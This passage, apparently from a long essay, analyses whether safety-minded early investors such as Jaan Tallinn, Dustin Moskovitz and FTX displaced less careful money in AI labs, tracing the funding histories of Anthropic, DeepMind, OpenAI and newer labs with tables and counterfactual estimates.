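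Tallinn's policy rests on three premises: that the lab would get the money anyway, that the displaced investor would have behaved worse as an owner, and that the displaced money won't go to a more careless rival. If all three hold, displacement is also cheap, because the investor receives shares and may make a profit, whereas Open Philanthropy could never get its $30 million back from OpenAI.

Whether the lab would get its money anyway and whether a rival would benefit both depend on how much money investors want to put into AI labs. When money is plentiful, the lab can easily replace a careful investor, and a rival with a good team will get funded whether or not someone has just lost a place in another company's round. Displacement therefore works best when the lab doesn't need the careful investor's money. When money is scarce, the lab may need the careful investor to survive, and the investor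 he displaces may be another lab's only hope of funding.

### Whether venture capitalists would have paid for the first round

In 2025 a critic told Tallinn online that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if he and Moskovitz had refused to invest, and that it might have lost much of its support if the wider community of people worried about AI had turned against it. Tallinn replied that the founders would have had no more trouble setting up the company or raising an equivalent sum, perhaps at a better price, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start. As he understood it, the founders didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. The critic then accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

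If Tallinn is right about the price, the founders gave up part of their own stake to have investors they trusted. That would be good evidence that they expected trouble from venture capitalists, because founders rarely turn down a higher price without a reason. But Tallinn was guessing about the offers, and he has an interest in believing that venture capitalists would have paid, because then he is not to blame for adding another company to the race to build AGI.

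Dario Amodei knows better than Tallinn what other offers he had, but he said little about them at the time. When Anthropic announced the round, he said the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". This fits Tallinn's account, since most venture capitalists would have wanted to hear about customers, but it doesn't show whether any of them had offered to invest.

Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn reached out as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language retelling of a Forbes article, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both could be true, because the two men had already met through Yudkowsky's institute. They had also talked regularly while Amodei was at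 OpenAI, where Tallinn once offered to fund safety research but never did. Amodei had at least some alternatives if he was asking several people, but if Tallinn got in first, the founders may never have needed to find out what venture capitalists would pay.

Tallinn's best evidence is that other companies started by former OpenAI staff got venture capital from the beginning. But their largest rounds came after ChatGPT, when investors were very eager to own part of an AI lab, so they are weak evidence about 2021. Earlier rounds were smaller. Cohere, which former Google researchers founded to build language models, raised $40 million in September 2021. Adept, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google, raised $65 million in April 2022, about half of what Anthropic raised in its first round. Both companies planned to sell products to businesses, which should have made them easier to fund than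 a lab that wanted to focus on research.

On the other hand, Anthropic's team had worked on GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day, and on the scaling laws that predict how much a model improves with more computing power. Few start-ups could offer investors anything comparable. Money was also unusually easy to raise, and much easier than when Hassabis was looking for it in 2010. American start-ups received more than $300 billion of venture capital in 2021, and Anthropic's $124 million was about 0.04% of that.

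Anthropic would have had perhaps a two in three chance of raising about the same sum that year without any of its safety-motivated investors, and a much better chance of raising half as much. The critic was probably right that starting would have been harder if they had all refused, but that is unlikely to have stopped the company.

If Tallinn alone had refused to invest, it would have mattered much less. Moskovitz, who was already in the round and had well over $10 billion, could have paid for all of it, and so could Eric Schmidt. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and the company raised its money without him. So Tallinn by himself may not have displaced any investors who cared less, because Moskovitz or the Center for Emerging Risk Research might have bought his shares if he had stayed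 out. Only the group as a whole can plausibly claim to have kept venture capitalists out.

### What a venture capitalist would have done differently

A venture capital fund, with its own investors to repay, might have pressed Anthropic to sell something quickly. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. An impatient investor, especially one with a seat on the board, might have fought a decision like that.

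This is easy to exaggerate. There is no sign that Tallinn or Moskovitz had any part in the decision about Claude, and founders who had left OpenAI over safety might have made the same choice with any investors. Venture capitalists also vary. Founders Fund, for one, never made DeepMind produce anything to sell. Investors were competing for deals when Anthropic was raising money, so Amodei could probably have found a patient one.

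Two venture firms, Menlo and Lightspeed, eventually became large shareholders too, each holding about $25 billion of Anthropic's shares after its first week on the stock market (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, names Amazon and Google among the other investors who made fortunes. The safety-motivated investors of 2021 therefore only delayed the arrival of ordinary investors. The delay could still have been useful, because a start-up with a few dozen employees and no product is easier for investors to pressure than one that many investors want to own.

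By the time of the listing, it hardly mattered who held the ordinary shares. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before going public, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so the other shareholders can't elect any director on their own. A careful investor who kept his shares until 2026 was therefore no longer keeping much power from anyone else. But these arrangements came after the first round, so they don't show that a venture capitalist would have been harmless in 2021.

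### What the investor does with the profit

An investor can also make a difference by how he uses his profits. Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on making AI safe, and he thinks Moskovitz has followed a similar policy. Most of a venture fund's profit goes to the pension funds, universities and rich families that invested in it, and very little of that would reach AI safety. This part of Tallinn's case doesn't depend on votes, board seats or anything the lab does.

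He adds that AI safety needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would be worth most, so the investment works a bit like insurance. But for years he couldn't donate the gains, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Tallinn said in 2025 that this was a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy did not work well if AGI was very near. The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he does much of his giving, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He said about half of his philanthropy was not on that list.

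Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). That is a little under 1% of the company, about the same fraction as his fund once had of DeepMind. The stock-market listing should let him sell, although early shareholders usually have to wait some months. He may think he has little time, since he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). To spend $18 billion in three years, he would have to give away $6 billion a year, roughly 150 times what the fund listed for 2024.

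In the same interview, Tallinn called for a halt to AI training but said current models could stay in use. An ordinary shareholder probably wouldn't say this a few weeks after a record listing, since a halt could cost him billions. So Tallinn has at least behaved differently from the investors he hoped to displace. But Anthropic is still training models, and Tallinn had already decided by 2023 that his original plan had failed.

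### Where the displaced money went

A venture capital fund that can't invest in Anthropic will look for another company, because it has promised to invest its money within a few years. If it picks an AI lab with less interest in safety, the more careful investor who took its place at Anthropic may have made things worse.

For the first round this was probably a small problem. Few start-ups were trying to build AGI in 2021, and most venture capital went into business software, finance, health care and cryptocurrency. If a fund had lost the chance to invest $50 million in Anthropic and had picked its next investment at random from the market, almost none of the money would have reached a rival lab. A fund that specifically wanted to invest in language models might well have chosen Cohere next. But Cohere found investors easily, so an extra one would have affected its share price more than its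 budget.

The risk is greater when the displaced investor is a fund that has already decided to own part of an AGI lab and is only choosing which one. Such funds were rare before ChatGPT and became common afterwards. By that later period, several labs were raising billions of dollars at a time, and a careful investor who took up part of Anthropic's round could have sent another investor to a competitor. Tallinn's policy therefore made more sense in 2021 than it would have in 2023.

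### FTX's half a billion dollars

FTX provided about $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised in its second round, or 86%. That was 71% of all the money Anthropic had announced across its first two rounds.

Reports disagree on when FTX invested. Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, from March 2024, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* both give 2021. But Anthropic announced the round in April 2022, and Tallinn has stressed that FTX took no part in the first round and bought its shares later, when the company was well on its way. FTX may have agreed to invest, or even paid part of the money, in late 2021, before the round closed. The date matters because a substitute for FTX would have been easier to find that autumn than the following spring. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in November 2021 and had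 lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of April 2022.

Anthropic wanted so much money partly because it planned to study safety on large models, which require a great deal of computing power. It had begun to work out how small language models function by taking them apart mathematically, and had trained larger ones to be more helpful and less harmful. It had also published an analysis of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and argued that this finding showed the need for safety research on large models. Amodei said the company would "explore the predictable scaling properties of machine learning systems" while looking closely at the problems that nobody could predict. Anthropic could use the same computers to make models more capable as well as safer.

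Anthropic named no venture capital firms among its second-round investors. Besides Bankman-Fried and Tallinn, it listed McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Ellison ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and Singh was a senior executive at FTX, so even some of the remaining $80 million came from his circle. Moskovitz and Schmidt, the two richest investors in the first round, are not on the list. They may have been unwilling to pay more, or FTX may have left them little to buy.

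Probably no one else would have put in half a billion dollars before ChatGPT. Inflection, which Suleyman founded with Reid Hoffman and another former DeepMind researcher in 2022, raised $225 million that spring, even with two very famous founders. Cohere raised $125 million in February. The best precedent for a larger sum was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, but Microsoft had its own reasons, since OpenAI would spend much of the money on Microsoft's computers. Google might have made a similar deal with Anthropic, and it did invest $300 million after FTX failed.

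The table applies the displacement formula to FTX's $500 million. It assumes that the other investors would still have put in their $80 million, which is generous, because some of them were Sam Bankman-Fried's colleagues.

| What Anthropic would have raised without FTX | FTX money that displaced other money | FTX money that enlarged the round | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million (nobody new) | None | $500 million | 0% |
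| $225 million (as much as Inflection) | $145 million | $355 million | 29% |
| $330 million | $250 million | $250 million | 50% |
| $580 million (the same) | $500 million | None | 100% |

There was perhaps a one in ten chance that other investors would have supplied the whole sum in the spring of 2022. More likely, Anthropic would have raised between $150 million and $300 million and tried again a year later. In that case, between 14% and 44% of FTX's money displaced other investors, and the rest was extra funding that made Anthropic bigger. Any good or harm the money did came mostly from the extra funding, and Tallinn's argument covers only the smaller share that displaced other investors.

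FTX's terms would also have been hard to match. Its shares had no votes, as CryptoSlate reports and Tallinn has confirmed. Press reports at the time put Anthropic's valuation in this round at about $4 billion, so FTX was buying roughly an eighth of the company without any say in electing its directors. A venture capitalist paying that much would normally have wanted votes and probably a board seat. If Anthropic had needed the money badly enough to agree, that investor could have had real power, and FTX would have helped by taking its place. But anyone willing to buy non-voting shares would have helped in the same way, whether or not they cared about safety.

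### Where FTX got the money

Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of his fortune and often talked about the risks of AI, so in 2022 he looked like an investor who cared. FTX collapsed that November, when its customers tried to withdraw their deposits and much of the money was gone. A year later, a jury convicted him of seven crimes, including defrauding those customers. Roberts (2023), in *From FTX to Coinbase ventures*, called the Anthropic investment a jackpot that Bankman-Fried had stumbled on while squandering customers' money "left and right".

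FTX mixed its accounts so badly that particular dollars are hard to trace, but at least some of the $500 million probably belonged to its customers, who had deposited it to trade cryptocurrency and did not know they were financing an AI lab. If "money that doesn't care" means money whose owner ignores the harm he does to other people, FTX's money was a poor replacement for it.

The fraud makes it still less likely that Anthropic could have found a similar investor, even among people who shared Bankman-Fried's stated concern about AI. He could pay $500 million for non-voting shares in a company with 40 employees and no product partly because he was so careless with other people's money. An honest investor with as much money would have had to explain the purchase to somebody.

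### What became of FTX's shares

A careful investor displaces a less careful one only while holding the shares. Tallinn could decide when to sell his, but Bankman-Fried lost that choice in November 2022. His shares passed to the FTX estate, whose managers had to raise as much as they could for customers and other creditors, and had no reason to prefer a buyer who worried about AI.

An attempt to sell the shares fell through in June 2023 after buyers had examined the deal at length, according to FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*. The delay was lucky for the creditors, since Anthropic's value rose quickly that year. In February 2024 a judge allowed the estate to sell. By then the estate's stake had fallen to 7.84%, because Anthropic had issued more shares since FTX bought an eighth of the company.

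In March the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its stake for $884 million. BTW Media lists the main buyers, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives the amounts the largest agreed to pay. The figures for Fidelity's funds imply a price of about $30 a share. Where neither report gives a number, the table shows an estimate based on that price.

| Buyer | Paid | Shares |
|---|---|---|
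| ATIC Third International Investment Company, an affiliate of Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala | nearly $500 million | 16 million |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | nearly $100 million | about 3.3 million (estimate) |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | just over $44 million | nearly 1.5 million |
| Others, including HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation | about $240 million | about 8 million (estimate) |
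| Total | $884 million | about 29 million (estimate) |

The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million. It received about $1.33 billion in total, roughly 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, slightly less than the $18.4 billion valuation at which the company had last sold shares.

So within about two years, shares that an effective altruist had bought belonged to a Gulf state's investment company, a trading firm, a fund manager and various others. Except for the Ford Foundation, which is a charity, the buyers presumably wanted a profit. Tallinn had wanted to displace investors of this kind, and they came in at the first forced sale. An ordinary venture fund would very likely have held its shares for longer than FTX did.

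Anthropic did more than FTX to keep out owners it didn't want. The Block, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's executives had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. FinanceFeeds' headline extends the ban to the United Arab Emirates, but its article lists Mubadala as still under consideration, and Mubadala's affiliate ended up with more than a third of FTX's Anthropic shares. A company that can refuse buyers has some protection against careless owners, whoever its first investors were, although this refusal seems to have had more to do with foreign policy than with safety.

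The new owners got no votes, so they could do little damage to Anthropic's plans, but the sale changed who profited. Even if Anthropic's later share sales had diluted FTX's 7.84% stake by two-thirds, it would have been worth more than $50 billion in December 2026. Bankman-Fried might once have given much of that to causes such as AI safety. Instead, the estate's creditors received $1.33 billion before costs, and the buyers kept the rest of the gain.

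Tallinn can now either keep his shares or sell them, a choice Bankman-Fried never had. Keeping them prevents someone who may care less about AI safety from owning them, but it ties up money he could spend on that cause. If he sells on the open market, he can't control who buys them. There was a good case for keeping the shares in 2021, when a large shareholder might have influenced a small company. Now that the founders and the trust control the board, his votes would give a buyer very little influence, and selling would free billions of dollars for grants.

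## What happened when funders stopped, and how other labs found money

Founders Fund backed away from DeepMind in 2013, Musk stopped most of his payments to OpenAI in 2017, and Bankman-Fried could put no more money into Anthropic after November 2022. These cases are the best available evidence of how the labs would have done without those funders. If someone else soon paid instead, the original funder's money was probably replaceable, at least by then.

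### DeepMind after Founders Fund gave up the lead

Thiel had lost interest in investing more by late 2012, but his firm, Founders Fund, didn't leave DeepMind altogether. In 2013 it was going to lead DeepMind's Series C, which aimed to raise $65 million. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Nosek kept promising Hassabis the firm's support. Nosek's partners, who didn't go to the board meetings in London, kept asking whether there would be a product. At the last minute the firm refused to lead the round, though it still put some money in.

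The only breakdown of the round comes from tianpan.co, which gets some other details wrong. It lists $13.6 million from Horizons Ventures and $9.2 million from Founders Fund, out of a total of just over $25 million. That leaves little more than $2 million from everyone else, including Tallinn's fund.

The Breakdown gives a different account of the withdrawal, in which Founders Fund broke a promise to invest $10 million and Hassabis found a replacement so late that DeepMind nearly missed payroll. If the firm promised $10 million and paid $9.2 million, it held back less than $1 million, yet the round fell about $40 million short. Other investors may have taken the lead investor's retreat as a warning and held back their own money, or they may never have been as committed as DeepMind hoped.

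Solina Chau of Horizons, who had already wanted more shares, was able to provide money quickly, but it solved the problem only briefly. According to the Millicosm *Book review*, Hassabis was spending half his time in California looking for investors, and he hated it. After the payroll scare, he took another look at an email from Alan Eustace, who was assembling AI teams for Google's co-founder Larry Page.

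Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about 14 months after Thiel lost interest and probably only a few months after his firm gave up the lead. Facebook and Musk also wanted to buy the company. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby says that Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. DeepMind therefore had at least three potential buyers, even though it had trouble finding people to fund it as an independent research lab.

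Google's negotiator began by valuing 30 to 40 core researchers at about $10 million each, or $300 million to $400 million in total, according to tianpan.co. DeepMind's founders used Facebook's interest to raise the price to $650 million. Founders Fund's 27% was worth about $178 million at that price, so the partners who had worried about the lack of a product made a large profit, even though DeepMind never made one.

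The $650 million went to the shareholders, while DeepMind itself got a research budget, which Mallaby puts at nearly $10 billion over the next ten years. Its staff eventually cost $260 million a year, so the $9.2 million from Founders Fund would have covered 13 days of staff costs.

In return, Google got the whole company, which left the founders with no stake to sell to another investor. Hassabis and Suleyman later persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google would not give the company up and the plan failed.

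Founders Fund's withdrawal probably brought DeepMind's sale forward rather than caused it. If the firm had led the full $65 million round, DeepMind could probably have stayed independent for another year or two, but not much longer. No venture capital firm of the time would have paid hundreds of millions of dollars a year for research, and Page could have made the same offer of computers in 2015.

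### OpenAI after Musk

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in 2026 that Musk stopped his $5 million quarterly donations during talks about the lab's future, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Savitt said Musk was using the money to bully the other founders.

OpenAI presented the situation more favorably at the time. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that he would "continue to donate and advise", but his only donations after that went towards the rent. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Hoffman was giving significantly more and welcomed several new donors, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, Gabe Newell and Tallinn. Tallinn's inclusion is a little surprising, because he reportedly offered OpenAI money for safety research but never gave it. He may have made a general donation instead, or OpenAI may have announced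 a donation that he never paid, as happened with several of the 2015 pledges.

These donors kept OpenAI going, but they couldn't pay for the computers it wanted. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, 26 months after Musk's last quarterly payment (if AP's date of May 2017 is right) and 17 months after he left the board.

Hoffman and the other donors of 2018 replaced Musk's donations. Microsoft put in as much as Musk would have given in 50 years at $5 million a quarter, which paid for a much larger lab. The broadcaster Michigan Public (2026) reported that the founders, including Musk, had decided before he withdrew that they needed a profit-making company to raise large sums and attract the best staff. His withdrawal made that need more urgent. OpenAI could have put off looking for a company like Microsoft only if he had paid the full $1 billion he once guaranteed, and perhaps only for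 a couple of years.

Microsoft's terms looked generous because its share of OpenAI's profits was capped. Altman assured Musk in March 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", according to Courthouse News. Musk testified that the cap was why he saw no problem with Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021, The Mendocino Voice reported. But Microsoft could also gain in other ways, because OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's computers and in 2020 gave it an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

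Musk might have been the more demanding investor. Savitt said Musk had wanted more than half of the for-profit company. Bloomberg's milder account was that Musk thought his share should reflect his position as the biggest backer. If Savitt was right, OpenAI replaced Musk with a company that asked for less control and paid 26 times as much as he had given in total.

OpenAI had few other places to get $1 billion and the computers to spend it on. In about 2019 it reportedly proposed a joint venture to DeepMind, which Hassabis declined. Amazon had given OpenAI a little help at the beginning and had plenty of computers. It is difficult to name anyone else who could have supplied both the money and the machines.

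### Anthropic after FTX

FTX had already paid for its shares when it collapsed, so Anthropic kept the money, but it lost its richest backer's help with the next round. This case is therefore a weaker test of what happens when a funder stops than the other two.

Google stepped in within three months, announcing a partnership with Anthropic on 3 February 2023. Mollman (2023) reported that it was paying $300 million for roughly 10% of the company. A separate agreement gave Anthropic access to Google's computers and made Google its preferred cloud provider. Clark, in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, puts the investment at $400 million. Paying $300 million for a tenth of Anthropic would value it at $3 billion, less than the roughly $4 billion valuation at which FTX had invested. Paying $400 million would match that valuation, so Clark's figure may be the better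 one, although the 10% is approximate.

The venture capital firm Spark Capital invested next. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023) reported a $300 million round in March. When Anthropic announced its Series C that May, the total was $450 million, and the investors included Google and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom. That total may include some of Google's earlier money, so adding the two could count it twice. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark, joined Anthropic's board, whereas FTX had bought non-voting shares. In September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion, eight times what FTX had paid.

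ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, which was lucky for Anthropic. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI the following January, and Google now had a reason to want a stake in a rival to OpenAI. Even so, Spark valued Anthropic at only $4.1 billion before its investment, almost the same as FTX had a year earlier. So other investors needed to see ChatGPT succeed before they would pay FTX's price. If FTX had failed in the spring of 2022, before its money arrived, Anthropic would have had a much harder year.

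### How far large companies replaced the lost money

| | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder who stopped | Founders Fund, as lead investor | Musk, except for the rent | FTX |
| Date | 2013; Thiel himself by late 2012 | May 2017 | November 2022 |
| Loss to the lab | About $40 million of a planned $65 million | $20 million a year | Future investment only |
| Smaller investors and donors who helped | Horizons, $13.6 million, almost at once | Hoffman and others, from late 2017 | Spark and others, $450 million, within six months |
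| Large company | Google, $650 million to shareholders, then nearly $10 billion for research | Microsoft, $1 billion | Google, $300 million or $400 million |
| Months until it paid | 14 at most | 26 | Under 3 |
| What it gained | The whole company | A capped share of profits and a large customer | About 10% and a large customer |

In every case, a large technology company ended up funding the lab. The best explanation is that the growing labs needed computers that only a few companies owned, and those companies could invest knowing that much of the money would come back as rent for the machines. The early funders would have become too small to support the labs even if they had stayed committed.

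The terms changed too, but in the labs' favor. Google paid $6.5 million for each percentage point of DeepMind and $30 million to $40 million for each point of Anthropic. In 2014 a lab that needed Google's computers had to sell itself to Google, but in 2023 it could sell Google a tenth of the company and take money from Amazon a few months later.

All three labs had something to show by the time they needed new money. DeepMind had its Atari player, and OpenAI had beaten professional Dota players and built the language model GPT-2. Anthropic had a chatbot in testing and a team that had worked on GPT-3. In the formula for expected delay, the withdrawals suggest that r, the chance of replacement, was high for a good lab a few years old, and that d, the wait, ranged from weeks to a couple of years. They provide very little evidence about r for a lab that is just opening.

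The original funders also helped bring in their replacements. Musk bragged to Page about his small stake in DeepMind, and according to the Millicosm review, this brought the company to Google's attention. Musk left OpenAI after three years, but he also claimed credit for the involvement of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said, "The only reason he's in this thing is because of me." Musk had every reason to exaggerate in court, but if he was even partly right, Microsoft would have been less likely to invest if he hadn't backed OpenAI in 2015.

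### Vicarious, a lab with the same backers

Money from prominent investors didn't guarantee a leading lab. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010, the year DeepMind started. Like DeepMind's founders, they wanted to build general intelligence by learning from the brain, and they had no product. Founders Fund backed both labs. Moskovitz invested in Vicarious in a $15 million round in 2012. Musk and Zuckerberg joined a $40 million round in March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, which both men had wanted to buy. By then Vicarious had raised about as much as DeepMind had before its sale.

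In 2013 Vicarious announced a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. It had built the program on its own brain-inspired models, while DeepMind used the deep neural networks that soon came to dominate the field. Vicarious later turned to robotics, where its small revenue seems to have made investors value it less. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million, less than a sixth of what Google paid for DeepMind in 2014.

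DeepMind and Vicarious started in the same year with overlapping backers and similar sums, so early money can't explain why only DeepMind succeeded. But after 2014 DeepMind was getting nearly $1 billion a year from Google, far more than Vicarious ever had. Vicarious also seems to have bet on the wrong kind of model, though with more computers it might have changed course sooner. The comparison suggests that Thiel's first cheque wasn't enough to produce a leading lab.

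It also shows that investors who can't get into the lab they want may fund another one. Musk and Zuckerberg still wanted a stake in an AI lab after Google bought DeepMind, and within weeks they had put some money into Vicarious.

### Labs founded since 2022

Several newer labs raised far more than DeepMind or Vicarious, mostly from ordinary investors. They include Inflection, Adept, Musk's xAI, and Mistral, which researchers from DeepMind and Meta started in Paris. They also include Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started with two colleagues, and Thinking Machines, started by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

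| Lab | Founded | First large round | Leading investors | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2022 | $225 million, 2022 | Greylock, Hoffman's venture firm | Most senior staff moved to Microsoft, March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | $65 million, April 2022 | Greylock and Addition | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of the team, June 2024 |
| Mistral | 2023 | €105 million, June 2023 | Lightspeed | ASML, which makes chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion round, September 2025 |
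| xAI | 2023 | $6 billion, May 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others | Merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX, February 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $1 billion, September 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others | Raised another $2 billion, April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $2 billion, July 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Two co-founders left for OpenAI, January 2026 |

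Safe Superintelligence contrasts most sharply with DeepMind. Sutskever said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and investors gave him $1 billion within about three months. In 2013 the partners at Founders Fund had decided against leading a $65 million round because DeepMind had no product. Although Sutskever put safety in the company's name, he got most of his money from leading venture capital firms. By 2024 a famous researcher concerned about safety no longer needed investors who shared his fears.

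Few founders were as famous as Sutskever, though. Everyone in the table had made a reputation at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google or Meta, or was already a billionaire. An unknown neuroscientist whose games company had failed might still have had trouble raising money in 2024. Investors backed the later labs partly because of what the first labs had achieved, so the later funding doesn't show that DeepMind could have replaced Thiel's money in 2010.

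Even with a lot of money, not all these labs stayed independent. Inflection raised another $1.3 billion in 2023, but most of its senior staff moved to Microsoft nine months later, according to *LLM History Series*, a set of slides on the history of language models. Adept's leaders went to Amazon in a similar way. Both labs had started with investors' money but, like DeepMind in 2014, found it hard to keep up without a large company's computers.

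### How the supply of money changed

The share of a company that founders sell in the first round is a useful measure of how scarce money was, because it doesn't depend much on how expensive AI research had become. Anthropic's row is approximate because the valuation for its first round comes from Longterm Wiki's *Series C*, an unofficial compilation.

| Period | Lab | Early money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
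| 2010 | DeepMind | $2.3 million | Nearly half |
| 2015 | OpenAI | $47 million in its first two years | None (donations) |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | About 23% |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | About 20% |
| 2025 | Thinking Machines | $2 billion | About 17% |

Thinking Machines raised about 870 times as much as DeepMind and sold a stake about a third the size. Inflation and the cost of computers can explain some of the increase in the amounts raised, but not why founders could keep so much more of their companies.

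In 2010 DeepMind's founders could raise some money besides Thiel's, but it took unusual effort. David Gammon, a British angel investor, said he would invest if his wife and three sons agreed, so Hassabis and Suleyman had to explain AGI to a boy in middle school. The family voted unanimously in favour. "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon," Hassabis told Mallaby, as The Breakdown reports. This seems to conflict with Mallaby's remark at the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B" to Thiel. Gammon probably couldn't pay for a lab himself but helped the founders reach the point where they could approach a venture fund, so both men may have been decisive.

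By 2015 rich people in technology were interested in AGI, but most investors still saw no business in it, so a charity could raise money for it more easily than a company could. OpenAI could find donors for tens of millions of dollars, but nobody would give it hundreds of millions until it could offer a share of the profits.

In 2021 a strong team could raise $50 million or $100 million from venture capitalists, especially if it planned to sell something, but FTX's $500 million was far above the normal range.

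After ChatGPT, the sums grew so fast that the old funders came back as different kinds of investor. The newsletter VC Tea reports that Founders Fund co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, though Longterm Wiki names only the investment firms GIC and Coatue as leaders. That round was about 460 times the size of the DeepMind round Founders Fund had refused to lead. Hassabis has also found it easier to raise money. Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he started inside Alphabet, raised $2.1 billion in May. Mallaby told Ferriss that former DeepMind staff in London are raising billions for new companies.

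So the chance that somebody else would have paid rose steeply between 2010 and 2024, apart from a probable dip in the spring of 2022. In 2024, a founder with Sutskever's reputation would almost certainly have found other funders.

### Labs that never found money

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all found new money when a funder stopped, but this is weak evidence that labs can usually replace a funder. People study these three because they became important, and they could hardly have become important if they had run out of money. Suppose 20 labs lose their main funder and only five find another. A historian who writes about three of the five will find that every lab replaced its funder, though the true rate is one in four. Including the later labs doesn't remove this bias, because each is known for having raised a large sum.

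One documented failure is Webmind, a New York company where Legg worked before his doctorate. It was trying to build a general intelligence when the dot-com crash cut off its funding. Nobody replaced the money, and it closed in 2001. Its technology may well have been hopeless, but investors at the time were unwilling to fund the work needed to find out.

The study of American angel investors by Kerr and colleagues avoids part of the problem, because it also followed the companies that investors turned down. At most about 30% of those companies found venture financing elsewhere. That is close to the roughly one-in-four chance that DeepMind would have replaced Thiel's money within a year, and far below the rate among labs that were already running, where all three found new money.

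The labs missing from the record around 2010 probably never got as far as a name. Hundreds of people at the Singularity Summit wanted to pitch to Thiel, and Hassabis got his interest by talking about bishops and knights in chess. If someone else there had an equally good plan but no such way to interest Thiel, they probably went back to their job.

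## Introductions, reputation and recruitment

Meeting Thiel gave Hassabis the chance to interest him in DeepMind. An introduction takes little effort to make, but it can be harder to replace than money, because any investor's money can pay the staff and few investors know the same people. Early backers' reputations also served as endorsements when they led other people to join a lab or invest in it. Some backers also passed an idea to someone who acted on it, perhaps by starting a rival.

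### From Yudkowsky to Google

Accounts of how contacts helped DeepMind rise usually start with Yudkowsky, who introduced its founders to Thiel. Thiel's partner Nosek then told Musk about the company, and Musk told Larry Page, whose company, Google, bought it.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's introduction comes from Mallaby's book. Altman gave Yudkowsky similar credit in a tweet in February 2023, but Altman had no part in DeepMind's funding and may have been repeating what he had heard. Legg and Hassabis were speaking at a conference that Thiel helped pay for, so they had perhaps a 70% chance of meeting him that year without the introduction. The meeting wasn't certain, because Hassabis had already spent a long time trying to arrange one. If they had missed Thiel, they would still have had about a one in four chance of raising a similar sum elsewhere within a year. Without the introduction, the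 chance that DeepMind would have gone without the money is therefore 0.3 × 0.75, or a little over one in five, which is a large effect for a brief conversation but not enough to credit Yudkowsky with DeepMind's existence.

The evidence that Nosek told Musk about DeepMind is mostly circumstantial. Musk owned 3% of the shares, but that doesn't show who told him about the company. Nosek is the most likely source, since he sat on DeepMind's board and had known Musk since PayPal. Thiel had known Musk just as long, so Musk would almost certainly have heard about DeepMind from one of them.

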